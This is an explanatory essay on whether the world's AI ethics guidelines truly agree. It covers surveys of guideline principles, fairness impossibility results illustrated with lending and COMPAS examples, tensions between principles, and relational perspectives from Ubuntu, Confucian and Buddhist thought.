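# Is global agreement on AI ethics principles real or only superficial?

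## What do the world's AI ethics guidelines agree on?

An AI ethics guideline is a document that sets out general principles for artificial intelligence, such as fairness, transparency and privacy. Most guidelines are soft law, meaning that no court can enforce them, but they can still influence the people who draft laws and design products. Google, IBM, Sony and Deutsche Telekom have written guidelines, and so have a committee of the British House of Lords, Norway's data protection authority, an international trade union federation and several societies of radiologists. States have also adopted common texts through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and through UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

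Nearly all of these guidelines appeared after 2016. Jessica Fjeld, a researcher at Harvard, told the university's Berkman Klein Center (2020) that in early 2018 she felt a new set of principles was coming out "every other day". She recognised a recurring vocabulary but wondered, "how similar was it really?"

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 guidelines and similar documents, of which 129 date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018 alone. Corrêa and colleagues point to the spread of machine learning into sensitive parts of life and a run of scandals as likely triggers of this surge. In 2016 journalists found that COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, had labelled Black people who did not reoffend as higher risk almost twice as often as white people who did not reoffend. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and the public learned that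 Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising. The dates fit only loosely, since the surge had begun before 2018. Self-interest probably played a part too, as companies answered demands for regulation with promises to regulate themselves.

Whether the resulting documents agree depends on what one compares. Two guidelines agree in wording if both contain the word "transparency". They agree in meaning only if both issuers want the same thing from it, which they don't if one wants published source code and the other wants a plain-language explanation. Agreement in priorities is harder, and requires both issuers to favor the same principle when two conflict, as when a hospital must choose between a more accurate system and one whose reasoning its doctors can follow. Agreement in action depends on what the issuers do after publication. Each kind of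 agreement can exist without the next, and a survey that counts principles in documents is mostly evidence about wording.

### The Zurich count

Most later work builds on a survey from ETH Zurich, in which Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) asked whether a global agreement on ethical AI was emerging. No database of guidelines existed, so they searched in stages. They found 27 eligible documents through four web pages that already listed guidelines. They then searched Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and checked the first 200 results for each, which added 28. Following up references added 17, and watching for new releases until April 2019 added 12, for a total of 84. Companies had issued 19 of these and government agencies 18; the rest came from universities, international bodies, professional associations, non-profits and others.

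One researcher read the documents and tagged every relevant passage, which produced 3,457 tags, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted the tags into thirteen ethical categories and merged two of these into others with very similar meanings, leaving eleven principles. A year later, two of the three authors carried out a similar survey for the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, and sorted 116 documents into the same eleven categories (Ienca and Vayena, 2020, *AI Ethics Guidelines*).

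| Principle | Jobin and colleagues, of 84 | Ienca and Vayena, of 116 | Terms under the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 101 (87%) | explainability, interpretability, disclosure and others |
| Justice and fairness | 68 (81%) | 97 (84%) | equality, bias, inclusion, access, redress and others |
| Non-maleficence | 60 (71%) | 84 (72%) | safety, security, harm, precaution and others |
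| Responsibility | 60 (71%) | 79 (68%) | accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 74 (64%) | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 (49%) | 58 (50%) | well-being, peace, common good and others |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 (40%) | 48 (41%) | consent, choice, empowerment and others |
| Trust | 28 (33%) | 41 (35%) | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 (17%) | 20 (17%) | environment, energy |
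| Dignity | 13 (15%) | 20 (17%) | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 (7%) | 10 (9%) | social security, cohesion |

Five principles appear in more than half of the 84 documents, which Jobin and colleagues describe as an emerging convergence, but no principle appears in all of them. The 2020 figures are only weak confirmation because Ienca and Vayena used the earlier survey as one of their sources and kept its categories, so the evidence is largely the same.

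The Zurich team also supplied much of the evidence against its own headline finding. In the passages behind its counts, it found that the documents differed in four ways: how issuers interpreted a principle, why they thought it important, which issues, fields or people they applied it to, and how they proposed to carry it out. The documents differed in all four ways on transparency. Some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, others the use of data, the limits of a system or the money invested in AI. Issuers usually argued that transparency reduces harm, but some cited the law or public trust, and a few cited democracy. Some applied the principle to automated decisions, others to the use of data or to interactions between people and machines. To carry it out, data protection offices and non-profits favoured audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

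Few issuers of guidelines defined responsibility, and they also disagreed about whether it falls on developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Some even asked whether an AI system might itself be accountable in the way a person is. Companies tended to write about benefits to customers, while other issuers wrote about benefits to everyone, the planet or "all sentient creatures".

Jobin and colleagues found little guidance in the documents on which principle should come first, how to settle conflicts between principles, or who should enforce the result. In their example, developers may need larger and more varied datasets to remove bias from a system, but people who want control over their personal data may refuse to provide it. A guideline that only lists fairness and privacy does not help resolve that conflict.

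### Five principles for six documents

Floridi and Cowls (2019) offered a more hopeful reading the same year in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. They worried that the number of guidelines would create a "market for principles", in which companies and governments choose the set that suits them. They selected only six documents, which were recent, dealt with AI and society as a whole, and came from reputable bodies that brought several groups together. These were the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration, the general principles of the engineers' association IEEE, a statement from the European Commission's ethics advisers, five principles from the House of Lords committee, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups.

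The six documents contained 47 principles in total. Floridi and Cowls compared these with the four principles of medical ethics, an approach known as principlism: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. Most of the material fitted, but one recurring demand did not, so they added a fifth principle, explicability, which covers how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. The five principles together covered all 47, and Floridi and Cowls found the overlap "impressive and reassuring". Four of the six documents touched on all five principles, while the Partnership on AI's covered four and the IEEE's covered three.

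Medical practitioners also disagree about moral theory, but the four principles give them a common vocabulary for discussing cases. If six groups with different members and purposes produce lists that fit the same scheme, that is some reason to think they share concerns and aren't just following a fashion for lists. Floridi and Cowls warned, however, that the meaning of every principle is contested, "with similar terms often used to mean different things", and that all six documents came either from initiatives with global scope or from Western liberal democracies. They wanted voices from other regions and cultures, including China, to broaden the framework.

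All six documents are also among the 84, so they are not a separate test of the Zurich result. Later guidelines did not arise independently either. Floridi and Cowls report that AI4People, a European forum Floridi chaired, adopted their framework, and that the European Commission's expert group, on which Floridi also sat, largely took it over. They also report that the expert group's work then influenced the OECD's recommendation, which reached 42 countries. A government may sincerely believe in a principle it borrowed, but the similarity between its text and the original is poor evidence that two societies reached the same view on their own.

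The Asilomar principles are the longest of the six lists, and the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how participants agreed on them. Staff at the institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected views on how to manage AI and condensed them into a list by looking for overlap. They surveyed the people due to attend a conference in January 2017 and revised the list. At the conference, small groups reworked it, sometimes into several competing versions of one principle, and the organisers polled all the attendees on each version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

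The *Asilomar AI Principles* had to meet a high bar for agreement, but only within a chosen group. The Future of Life Institute's page for the principles describes its conferences as "invite-only". The procedure also removed whatever the guests disputed, so it could only produce a list that nearly all of them agreed on.

Even then, signatories could read the same sentence in opposite ways. The "Capability Caution" principle states that, without consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the principles, agreed with this one as a matter of scientific method in comments that the Future of Life Institute published alongside them. But he disliked the hint that superhuman AI might come very soon, which he thought was a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist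 who signed, took it as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that.

### How categories make agreement

Every count above depends on how someone chose to group phrases. The 68 documents that Jobin and colleagues placed under justice and fairness may not share a single demand, because the category covers sixteen labels, including bias, inclusion, diversity, accessibility, remedy and redress. It includes both a company's promise to check its training data for bias and a campaign group's call for a right to appeal against a machine's decision. Dignity and trust, with one label each, were much less likely to be counted in many documents.

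Floridi and Cowls grouped the principles differently. They put privacy, a separate principle in the Zurich survey, under non-maleficence because they count violating it among the harms AI should not do. They put dignity and sustainability under beneficence, and solidarity under justice. These three are the rarest principles in the Zurich count, but grouping them under broad headings hides that. Beneficence looks almost universal, and the table of five principles doesn't show that few guidelines mention the environment. Floridi and Cowls do note in their text that only one of the six documents, from the European ethics advisers, defended solidarity.

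Measured agreement also depends on what counts as a mention. To compare regions, Ienca and Vayena used software to search for keywords and counted a theme as present if a document contained at least one match. The themes of privacy and of justice and fairness varied least between Europe and the rest of the world, which they took as a sign of stability across cultures. But this method counts a passing reference the same as a detailed commitment. From their own reading of the documents, they concluded that issuers "sharply disagree over the details of what should be done in practice".

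The agreement could still be real. "Explainability" and "intelligibility" do belong together, and a survey that counted every synonym separately would find no agreement. A fairer check is whether the same principles rank highest when other people collect different documents and use different categories.

### Larger samples

The guidelines largely agree on fairness, privacy, accountability and transparency. Fjeld and colleagues at the Berkman Klein Center compared 36 prominent documents in 2020. According to a summary by Corrêa and colleagues, they found fairness in all of the documents and the other three principles in more than 90% of them.

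Corrêa and colleagues objected to samples of prominent documents, arguing that a study of world opinion should not select its texts by popularity. Their 200 documents came from 37 countries and were in five languages. They drew on two existing collections, one of them from the Linking AI Principles project, and added what they could find on the web. Using a scheme of 17 principles, they found transparency in 82.5% of the documents and a category combining reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness in 78%. Fairness, privacy and accountability were the rest of the top five. Transparency also ranks first in the Zurich team's list, and its top five includes fairness, privacy and responsibility, under which that team counted accountability. Because the two schemes differ, the prominence of these four principles is unlikely to be an accident of one team's categories. Both studies show a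 common set of topics that guideline writers feel bound to cover.

Emphasis varied by issuer. Corrêa and colleagues found that the most frequently mentioned principle was transparency among governments (89.5%), reliability among companies (87.5%) and fairness among non-governmental organisations (88.2%). These differences may reflect different priorities, but frequency is only a rough guide, because an issuer can mention a principle and still sacrifice it before any other.

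Definitions varied as well. *ARCC* includes in transparency audits of algorithms and a right of individuals to know a system's purpose, limits and impact. *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence* defines it as people being able to "look under the hood" and receive explanations suited to their role, whether they are regulators, data scientists or customers. A firm could satisfy either definition and fail the other, since the second includes no audits or right to know and the first does not include tailored explanations. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argued in 2019 that such shared terms hide real moral and political disagreement.

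Little in the collection would bind anyone to act. Some 98% of the documents proposed soft law, and 4.5% proposed something stricter, in a few cases alongside soft measures. Even among government documents, only 18.7% proposed binding rules. Practical tools, such as self-assessment surveys or software for reducing bias, appeared in 2%. An issuer may act on a principle without publishing a tool for it, but outsiders then have little to check its conduct against.

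These counts are out of date because they describe AI ethics guidelines at their peak, before many governments had decided what they wanted from AI. The best current evidence is a survey of national AI strategies, which are government plans that cover research, skills and industry as well as ethics. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 countries and territories, found that 95 had published a strategy, and coded 74 strategies for their goals, approaches and principles.

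Ethical use of AI is a principle in 68 of the 74 strategies. Only support for national research is more common, appearing in 71. Human rights are a goal in just 23, while 59 aim to become a leader in AI. Respect for human dignity appears in fewer than 35, as does diversity and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence-within-convergence" because governments adopt the same high-level language but differ on what should give it substance.

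The figure of 68 is less informative than it seems, because "Ethical AI Use" is a broad code in Faveri and Bhasin's scheme, covering ten narrower ones that include privacy, transparency, dignity and inclusion. It is unsurprising that nearly every government favours ethical AI, since none would announce the opposite, but governments did differ on the narrower codes. The low figure for human rights may understate governments' support for them. The scheme includes rights as both a goal and a principle, and the figure of 23 counts only goals. A government may also protect rights through other laws and see no need to repeat them in a plan for AI. Faveri and Bhasin suspect something similar for national security, which is a goal in only 15 strategies.

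Faveri and Bhasin also argue that convergence sped up after 2020, as later governments adopted language that Canada, China and Finland had used first. The timing is uncertain because it rests on raw yearly totals, which include 18 strategies from 2019 but only three from 2017, a weakness they acknowledge. Their regional evidence is more informative. African national strategies closely follow the African Union's continental strategy, and Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little AI expertise of their own may have drawn heavily on it. If so, some of the similarity reflects limited expertise as much as agreement.

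### Who is missing

The evidence that agreement is global comes from geographically uneven samples. In the 2019 survey, the United States and the United Kingdom together supplied 34 of the 84 documents. None came from a country in Africa or South America, except through international bodies to which such countries belong. This was partly because Jobin and colleagues accepted texts only in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. They also warn that their search may have favoured English. A year later, Ienca and Vayena found documents from China, Russia and Mexico, but still none from Africa or South America.

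Corrêa and colleagues collected more than twice as many documents, but their collection has the same problem. South America, Africa and Oceania together account for less than 4.5% of it. China, which published more AI research than the United States in 2019, supplied 5.5%, and India 0.5%. Corrêa and colleagues, most of whom work in Brazil, reject the idea that people in underrepresented regions have no interest in AI ethics. They point to a body of African writing on the subject that their search missed because it took the form of academic papers and other texts rather than guidelines. A survey of guidelines can therefore only show agreement among the people who write them.

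African governments have since been included in the count. Faveri and Bhasin discuss the strategies of Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia, among others. But they read only English texts and left out eleven strategies for that reason. This probably affects Latin America most, because they list the strategies of Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay as being in Spanish.

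## Do the shared words mean the same thing?

Two governments can both promise fair AI while wanting incompatible things from it. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that guidelines make this easy because their issuers have compromised on wording without agreeing on what developers should build.

### From principles to requirements

Before a principle can affect a product, people have to turn it into norms, which are mid-level rules for a type of situation, and then turn the norms into requirements that engineers can build and test. For example, a bank might adopt the principle that AI should be fair. It might then choose the norm that its lending software should not turn away reliable borrowers from one ethnic group more often than those from another. To meet that norm, it might require that the two groups' rates of wrongful refusal differ by no more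 than two percentage points.

Neither step follows from the one before. The principle is just as compatible with a norm that the software should ignore ethnicity, and the original norm doesn't set how large a gap the bank may tolerate. Mittelstadt holds that such choices depend on the technology, its use and local norms, and that each is a moral decision that needs its own justification. The bank therefore can't defend its two-point limit by noting that most guidelines endorse fairness, because agreement on the principle doesn't extend to the limit.

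Mittelstadt calls high-level consensus encouraging and accepts that vague wording leaves room to adapt a principle to its context. He denies only that the consensus gives developers a common practical direction, and he predicts that they will end up with conflicting requirements. If he is right, we would expect the different readings that Jobin and colleagues found in their 84 documents.

One objection is that all general rules need interpretation, including a ban on dangerous driving, and nobody concludes that agreement on them is hollow. Mittelstadt answers that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" are essentially contested concepts, a term from Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). If two people disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils, they agree on what would settle the matter and can examine the paint. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they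 may have no such test. Both can have good reasons, and neither evidence nor a dictionary will settle the dispute. They disagree about the core of the concept, not just borderline cases.

People who dispute such a concept may still share it. In 1972 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He would want them to apply the concept of fairness to cases he had never thought about, not just to his own examples. A group can share a concept in this sense if its members agree on many clear cases of unfairness. They may still hold different conceptions of what makes those cases unfair, and so disagree about harder ones.

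Judged by Dworkin's distinction, the guidelines deserve more credit than Mittelstadt gives them. Issuers that promise fair AI probably agree that a bank should not charge a customer more out of racial hostility, but they may disagree when two reasonable conceptions of fairness lead to opposite conclusions.

### Two ways to be fair to a borrower

Suppose a bank's model flags loan applicants it predicts will default, and the bank refuses everyone it flags. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 applicants, and 500 in group A and 200 in group B would default. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags would default. The last column of the table shows what happens if the bank raises group B's rate of wrongful refusal to match group A's.

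| | Group A | Group B | Group B, error rates matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Repayers wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| Share of repayers wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The bank can call its original model fair because flagged applicants are equally likely to default in both groups. A reliable applicant from group A can call it unfair because she is four times as likely to be refused as a reliable applicant from group B. If the bank raises group B's error rate to match group A's, it refuses another 120 reliable people in group B, and only half of those flagged there would default. It would be kinder to lower group A's rate to 5%. But to do that and still catch 80% of defaulters, the bank would need a more accurate model, one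 whose flags in group A were right 94% of the time. Even with that model, flagged applicants would be more likely to default in one group than in the other.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that this conflict does not depend on how anyone builds the model. Her proof rests on an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

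In the equation, p is the group's base rate, the share of its members who default. PPV is the share of flags that are right, FNR is the share of defaulters the model misses, and FPR is the share of repayers it wrongly flags. The equation gives an FPR of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, only the base rate can vary, so different base rates produce different rates of wrongful refusal unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

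Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for models that give each person a probability. They set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated, so that in each group, for example, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% default. The average score of defaulters must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of repayers. A model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or both groups default at the same rate. The theorem also applies to human decision-makers.

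This conflict lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, the software for predicting reoffending. The journalists who accused it of bias compared the share of people in each group who were flagged as high-risk but did not reoffend. Among those who did not reoffend, Chouldechova's shorter 2016 version of the paper puts the share flagged at 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be right for either group. Both sides had their numbers right. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, COMPAS could have satisfied both sides only if its predictions had been perfect. All the data came from a single American county. Cultural differences may add to disagreement about fairness, but people who live under the same laws and look at the same figures can also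 disagree sharply.

The conflict is often milder in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a study of 18 real datasets in which researchers accepted small gaps between groups rather than exact equality, and found many models that came close on measures that formally conflict. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come very close on all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) derives a similar trade-off, in which designers must give up more fairness for the same predictive power as base rates move further apart. A lender might satisfy nearly everyone's definition of fairness if its groups default at 20% and 22%, but it has to choose between definitions if they default at 20% and 50%.

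Base rates can also change, since people respond to the way others judge them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models this and finds that a designer can sometimes meet both of Chouldechova's standards. In other cases the designer can make flags equally reliable only by giving each group different rewards or penalties, which many people would also call unfair.

Others would judge the bank by whether it refuses the same share of each group. It fails that test badly, refusing 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that this standard conflicts with equal error rates too, unless base rates match or the model guesses at random. Chouldechova thinks equal shares can suit hiring or university admissions but are hard to justify for predicting crime. If so, the right standard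 of fairness depends on the use, which supports Mittelstadt's claim that each use needs its own justification. A guideline that calls only for fairness is compatible with all of these standards.

### When principles conflict

Suppose everyone did agree on what each principle meant. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, point out that the principles would still conflict with each other. They call such a conflict a tension, meaning a case in which it appears necessary to give up one important value or goal to realise another, and they describe four:

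- Public services can improve by using more personal data, at a cost to privacy and autonomy.
- Algorithms can make decisions more accurate overall but treat some groups unfairly, especially groups that the data represent poorly.
- Personalised services and messages can suit each user better but weaken solidarity and citizenship.
- Automation can make life more convenient but threaten dignity and self-actualisation, for example if people lose skills they value.

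A list of principles can't settle a case where two of them conflict. The House of Lords committee declared it unacceptable to use an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that some algorithms diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors but may not be able to fully explain their diagnoses. A hospital that uses one puts beneficence ahead of explicability, and a hospital that refuses does the reverse. Both could cite the same guideline in their defence.

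Ranking the principles would help resolve conflicts between them, but a fixed ranking would be hard to defend. Few people would always put privacy above a highly effective cancer treatment, but few would give it up for slightly better advertising. Canca (2020) offers a partial ranking by separating core principles, such as autonomy, from instrumental ones, such as consent, privacy and transparency, which matter because they protect the core principles. On this view, a hospital might accept less transparency if it could protect its patients' autonomy in another way. But the ranking doesn't resolve conflicts between autonomy and beneficence, because both are core principles.

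Some tensions may be temporary. Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish strict trade-offs, in which more of one value always means less of another, from conflicts that arise only from current technology or institutions. Research into more interpretable models, for instance, might reduce the hospital's problem. Anyone who wants to use AI in the meantime has to choose between the values, and Whittlestone and colleagues think such choices need a political process with wide public involvement. They consider cost-benefit analysis insufficient on its own because the value judgements behind its numbers are often hidden.

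They also explain why guideline writers tend to avoid these choices. Nearly everyone can support AI "for the benefit of humanity" because the phrase commits them to little. By contrast, a pledge not to develop autonomous weapons is specific enough to hold a company to, and it has many opponents.

### The comparison with medicine

Medical ethics has the same problems. "Do no harm" does not settle whether a doctor may help a dying patient end her life. But the four principles of medical ethics have still shaped how doctors train and how hospitals make decisions. Mittelstadt credits this to four advantages that medicine has over AI development. Some of these differences have held up better than others since 2019.

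Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and their fiduciary duties oblige them to put the patient's interests first. Private AI developers owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. Hospitals also have budgets and drug companies seek profits, but Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation stops them from pursuing financial goals in ways that harm patients' interests. The contrast with medicine still seems right for a company that sells the same system to employers, insurers and police forces, whose interests may oppose those of the people they assess. It is weaker for a firm that makes diagnostic software for hospitals, because its customers share medicine's aims and must follow its rules.

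Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was paternalistic, and respect for patients' autonomy grew later. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research, including the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers have no comparable tradition, and Mittelstadt found the codes of their largest professional associations short and theoretical. This seems the least permanent of his contrasts, since medicine took more than a century to reach its present norms. But AI developers come from many disciplines and work on many kinds of product, so time alone may not give them a common ethic.

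Proven methods for putting principles into practice are still lacking. Hospitals have ethics committees, licensing schemes and precedents, and clinicians seldom reason directly from principles. Mittelstadt found methods for building values into technology, but researchers had tested them mostly in universities. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, practitioners often failed to turn concerns about fairness into measurable requirements. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) found that sources most often define fairness as non-discrimination or as context-dependent, and less often in formal terms. Techniques for detecting and reducing bias exist, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that using them without coordination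 can leave some protected groups worse off.

Accountability has changed the most. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose her licence, whereas in 2019 few laws beyond data protection applied specifically to AI developers. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy to provisions in legislation. Mittelstadt had written that the principled approach could be called a success if AI ethics led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties to users. Europe has gone part of the way, since it has created a legal duty to meet certain standards but not a duty to put users first.

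### What vague agreement can do

Defenders of AI ethics principles argue that critics expect too much of principles. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) makes this argument and says that communities have to turn principles into standards and rules. Elizabeth Seger, a researcher on AI governance, went further in a 2022 defence of principlism. She accepts that principles are only a starting point for rules and that companies can use them for ethics washing, which is gaining trust without changing their conduct. But she argues that principles also shape a profession's culture. Doctors once worked by the maxim "doctor knows best". A doctor who has absorbed the newer principle of respect for autonomy will make sure that a patient understands her options, while one who still follows the old maxim may do only the legal minimum to obtain consent. Likewise, developers who think about inclusion and explainability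 might design a diagnostic system differently from those who think mainly about efficiency.

Seger's argument depends little on how exactly a principle is defined, as long as people keep discussing it. It still holds even though developers understand fairness in different ways, because a vague word can still prompt them to check for a problem they would have missed. But it doesn't help with the bank's decision, since a developer who cares deeply about fairness still has to choose between equal error rates and equally reliable flags. The argument also assumes that developers form a community whose disapproval matters to them, which Mittelstadt doubts. Whether published principles have changed conduct is a separate, empirical question.

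In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) gives a different reason to value vague agreement. He describes "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on something without agreeing on all the theory behind it or all its consequences. He mainly defends agreements on particular outcomes. For example, people can agree on a law that protects an endangered species even if some value nature for itself, others want stable ecosystems and others think the species might yield a medicine.

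AI ethics principles mostly follow the opposite pattern, in which supporters agree on an abstraction but disagree about cases, just as people who all favour racial equality can be divided on affirmative action. Sunstein recognises this as another form of incompletely theorised agreement, and in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) he calls it crucial to making constitutions. Drafters who would never agree on the limits of free speech can still agree to protect it. Similarly, legislators have created regulatory agencies and required their rules to be "feasible" or to leave "a margin of safety". In both cases, the drafters leave the hard decisions to people who were not party to the agreement.

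In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They propose that researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term risks cooperate on selected policy projects while keeping their different outlooks. This is agreement on particulars, so it offers little support for lists of abstract principles.

A vague constitutional clause is useful because a court can later rule on its meaning and others must obey the ruling. Most AI guidelines have no body with that power. Yilma (2025), in *From Principles to Process*, notes that one inventory listed 173 of them by January 2024 and that their issuers rarely engaged with each other. Yilma compares them with the "internet bills of rights" that campaigners and governments issued over the previous two decades, many of them after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about surveillance. Those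 documents lost momentum, and Yilma expects AI principles to do the same unless an institutional process clarifies them.

Such a process can begin where principles have become law, because regulators and courts can apply the law to actual disputes. In Europe, the expert group's ethics guidelines came before the AI Act, so the vague agreement may have been a step towards binding rules, much as Sunstein's account suggests. Yilma found in 2025 that AI legislation was still rare outside Europe.

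Courts and regulators also settle meanings only for their own jurisdictions. European judges might decide that a fair lender must have equal error rates across groups, while judges elsewhere, applying a statute that also contains the word "fair", might require its flags to be equally reliable for each group. Lenders in both places would know what the law required, but a model that was lawful in one could be unlawful in the other.

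## Do people in different cultures hold different values about AI?

Two courts can interpret "fair" differently even if the people they serve want much the same thing. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that the usual principles assume an idea of the person that much of the world doesn't share. Privacy and autonomy are good tests of this claim because most guidelines treat them as belonging to an individual who controls her own data and makes her own choices.

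### Persons in relation

Sabelo Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) argues that the harms of AI, especially those of automated decisions, violate Ubuntu, an ethical outlook from sub-Saharan Africa. Its best-known maxim is that a person is a person through other people. According to a *Research summary* by Wright (2020), Mhlambi contrasts Ubuntu with Western philosophy, which tended to make reason the mark of a person. In Ubuntu, people become persons through how they treat their community, and they can lose that standing and regain it. Mhlambi judges conduct by whether it serves social progress, social harmony and human dignity.

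Ubuntu's relational view of people changes what privacy protects. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a liberal model in which each person has a right to control access to her data, and her consent makes it legitimate for others to collect it. But a woman who sends her DNA to a testing company also reveals facts about her brothers and cousins. A relational view could give her family a claim too, though her consent alone may be enough under the liberal model. Privacy can still matter as much under Ubuntu. Mhlambi condemns mass surveillance because it treats people as separate data points, which damages both them and their community. On that reasoning, one person's consent would not make it acceptable.

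The meaning of autonomy also differs between cultures. Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023) argue in *Decolonizing AI Ethics* that current guidelines on autonomy miss many ways of violating it, especially harms that continue the effects of colonisation. They want a relational version of the principle that draws partly on Ubuntu. *The Ubuntu Way* applies a similar idea to health research. Scientists would owe a participant respect because she is part of a community, and would have to consider the community's interests alongside hers.

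Scholars disagree about how much of Ubuntu is specific enough to use. The University of Cape Town article finds that writers on AI often invoke Ubuntu to affirm values that everyone already shares, with consent, autonomy and privacy as the main exceptions. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, is more sceptical, arguing that a developer can't turn "a person is a person through others" into a design. The maxim became the standard account of Ubuntu only in the early 1990s, and it comes from southern Africa, not the whole continent. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 mentioned Ubuntu, but the current one does not.

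Yilma also looked for Ubuntu in the AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's came close, with a list that includes people, the planet, peace and solidarity but doesn't name Ubuntu. Egypt's charter on responsible AI contains five principles that could come from any Western guideline, and presents Egypt as the first Arab or African country to adhere to the OECD's AI principles.

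The criticism of vagueness is justified, but it also applies to "fairness". The AI strategies of Mauritius and Ghana are weaker evidence because they show what officials borrowed, which may not be what Mauritians or Ghanaians value. The group that drafted Mauritius's strategy used mainly Western policies as its benchmark, and Ghana's drew heavily on a continental blueprint that doesn't address ethics.

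### Harmony and non-self

Confucian philosophers also begin with relationships. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) describes an ethical order that rests on harmonious relationships and on each person's work on their own character. This harmony leaves room for difference, since Confucius says in the *Analects* that the noble person seeks harmony without sameness. The philosopher Ruiping Fan applied this tradition to medicine in 1997, arguing that Western doctors follow a principle of self-determination, while East Asian doctors follow one of family determination, in which patient and relatives should reach a decision together. A diagnostic AI built on self-determination would report to the patient alone, while one built on family determination might report to the family, even if the patient wanted to keep her illness from them.

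Buddhists have a more radical reason to rethink privacy, because they deny that there is a lasting self for privacy to protect. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom argued in earlier work that a society still has good reason to forbid invasions of privacy, because people commit them out of greed or ill will and they cause suffering. The rule might look the same as a European one, but its purpose would be to reduce suffering rather than to protect individual sovereignty.

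*How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI* (Hongladarom, 2024) proposes those principles as a common basis for AI ethics. Hongladarom argues that people in all cultures share one material world and want to be happy and avoid suffering, so they can accept the practical conclusions without the Buddhist vocabulary. That may be right, but without the vocabulary the common basis offers little guidance. For example, a utilitarian and a Buddhist who both want less suffering may still disagree about whether an AI companion that soothes a lonely person relieves her suffering or strengthens her attachment.

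The Japanese case shows the risk of assigning one view to each country. In a 2005 paper on Japanese conceptions of privacy, Makoto Nakada and Takanori Tamura described how the same person can draw on either an imported legal idea of privacy or older norms about *seken*, the familiar social world, and about denial of the self.

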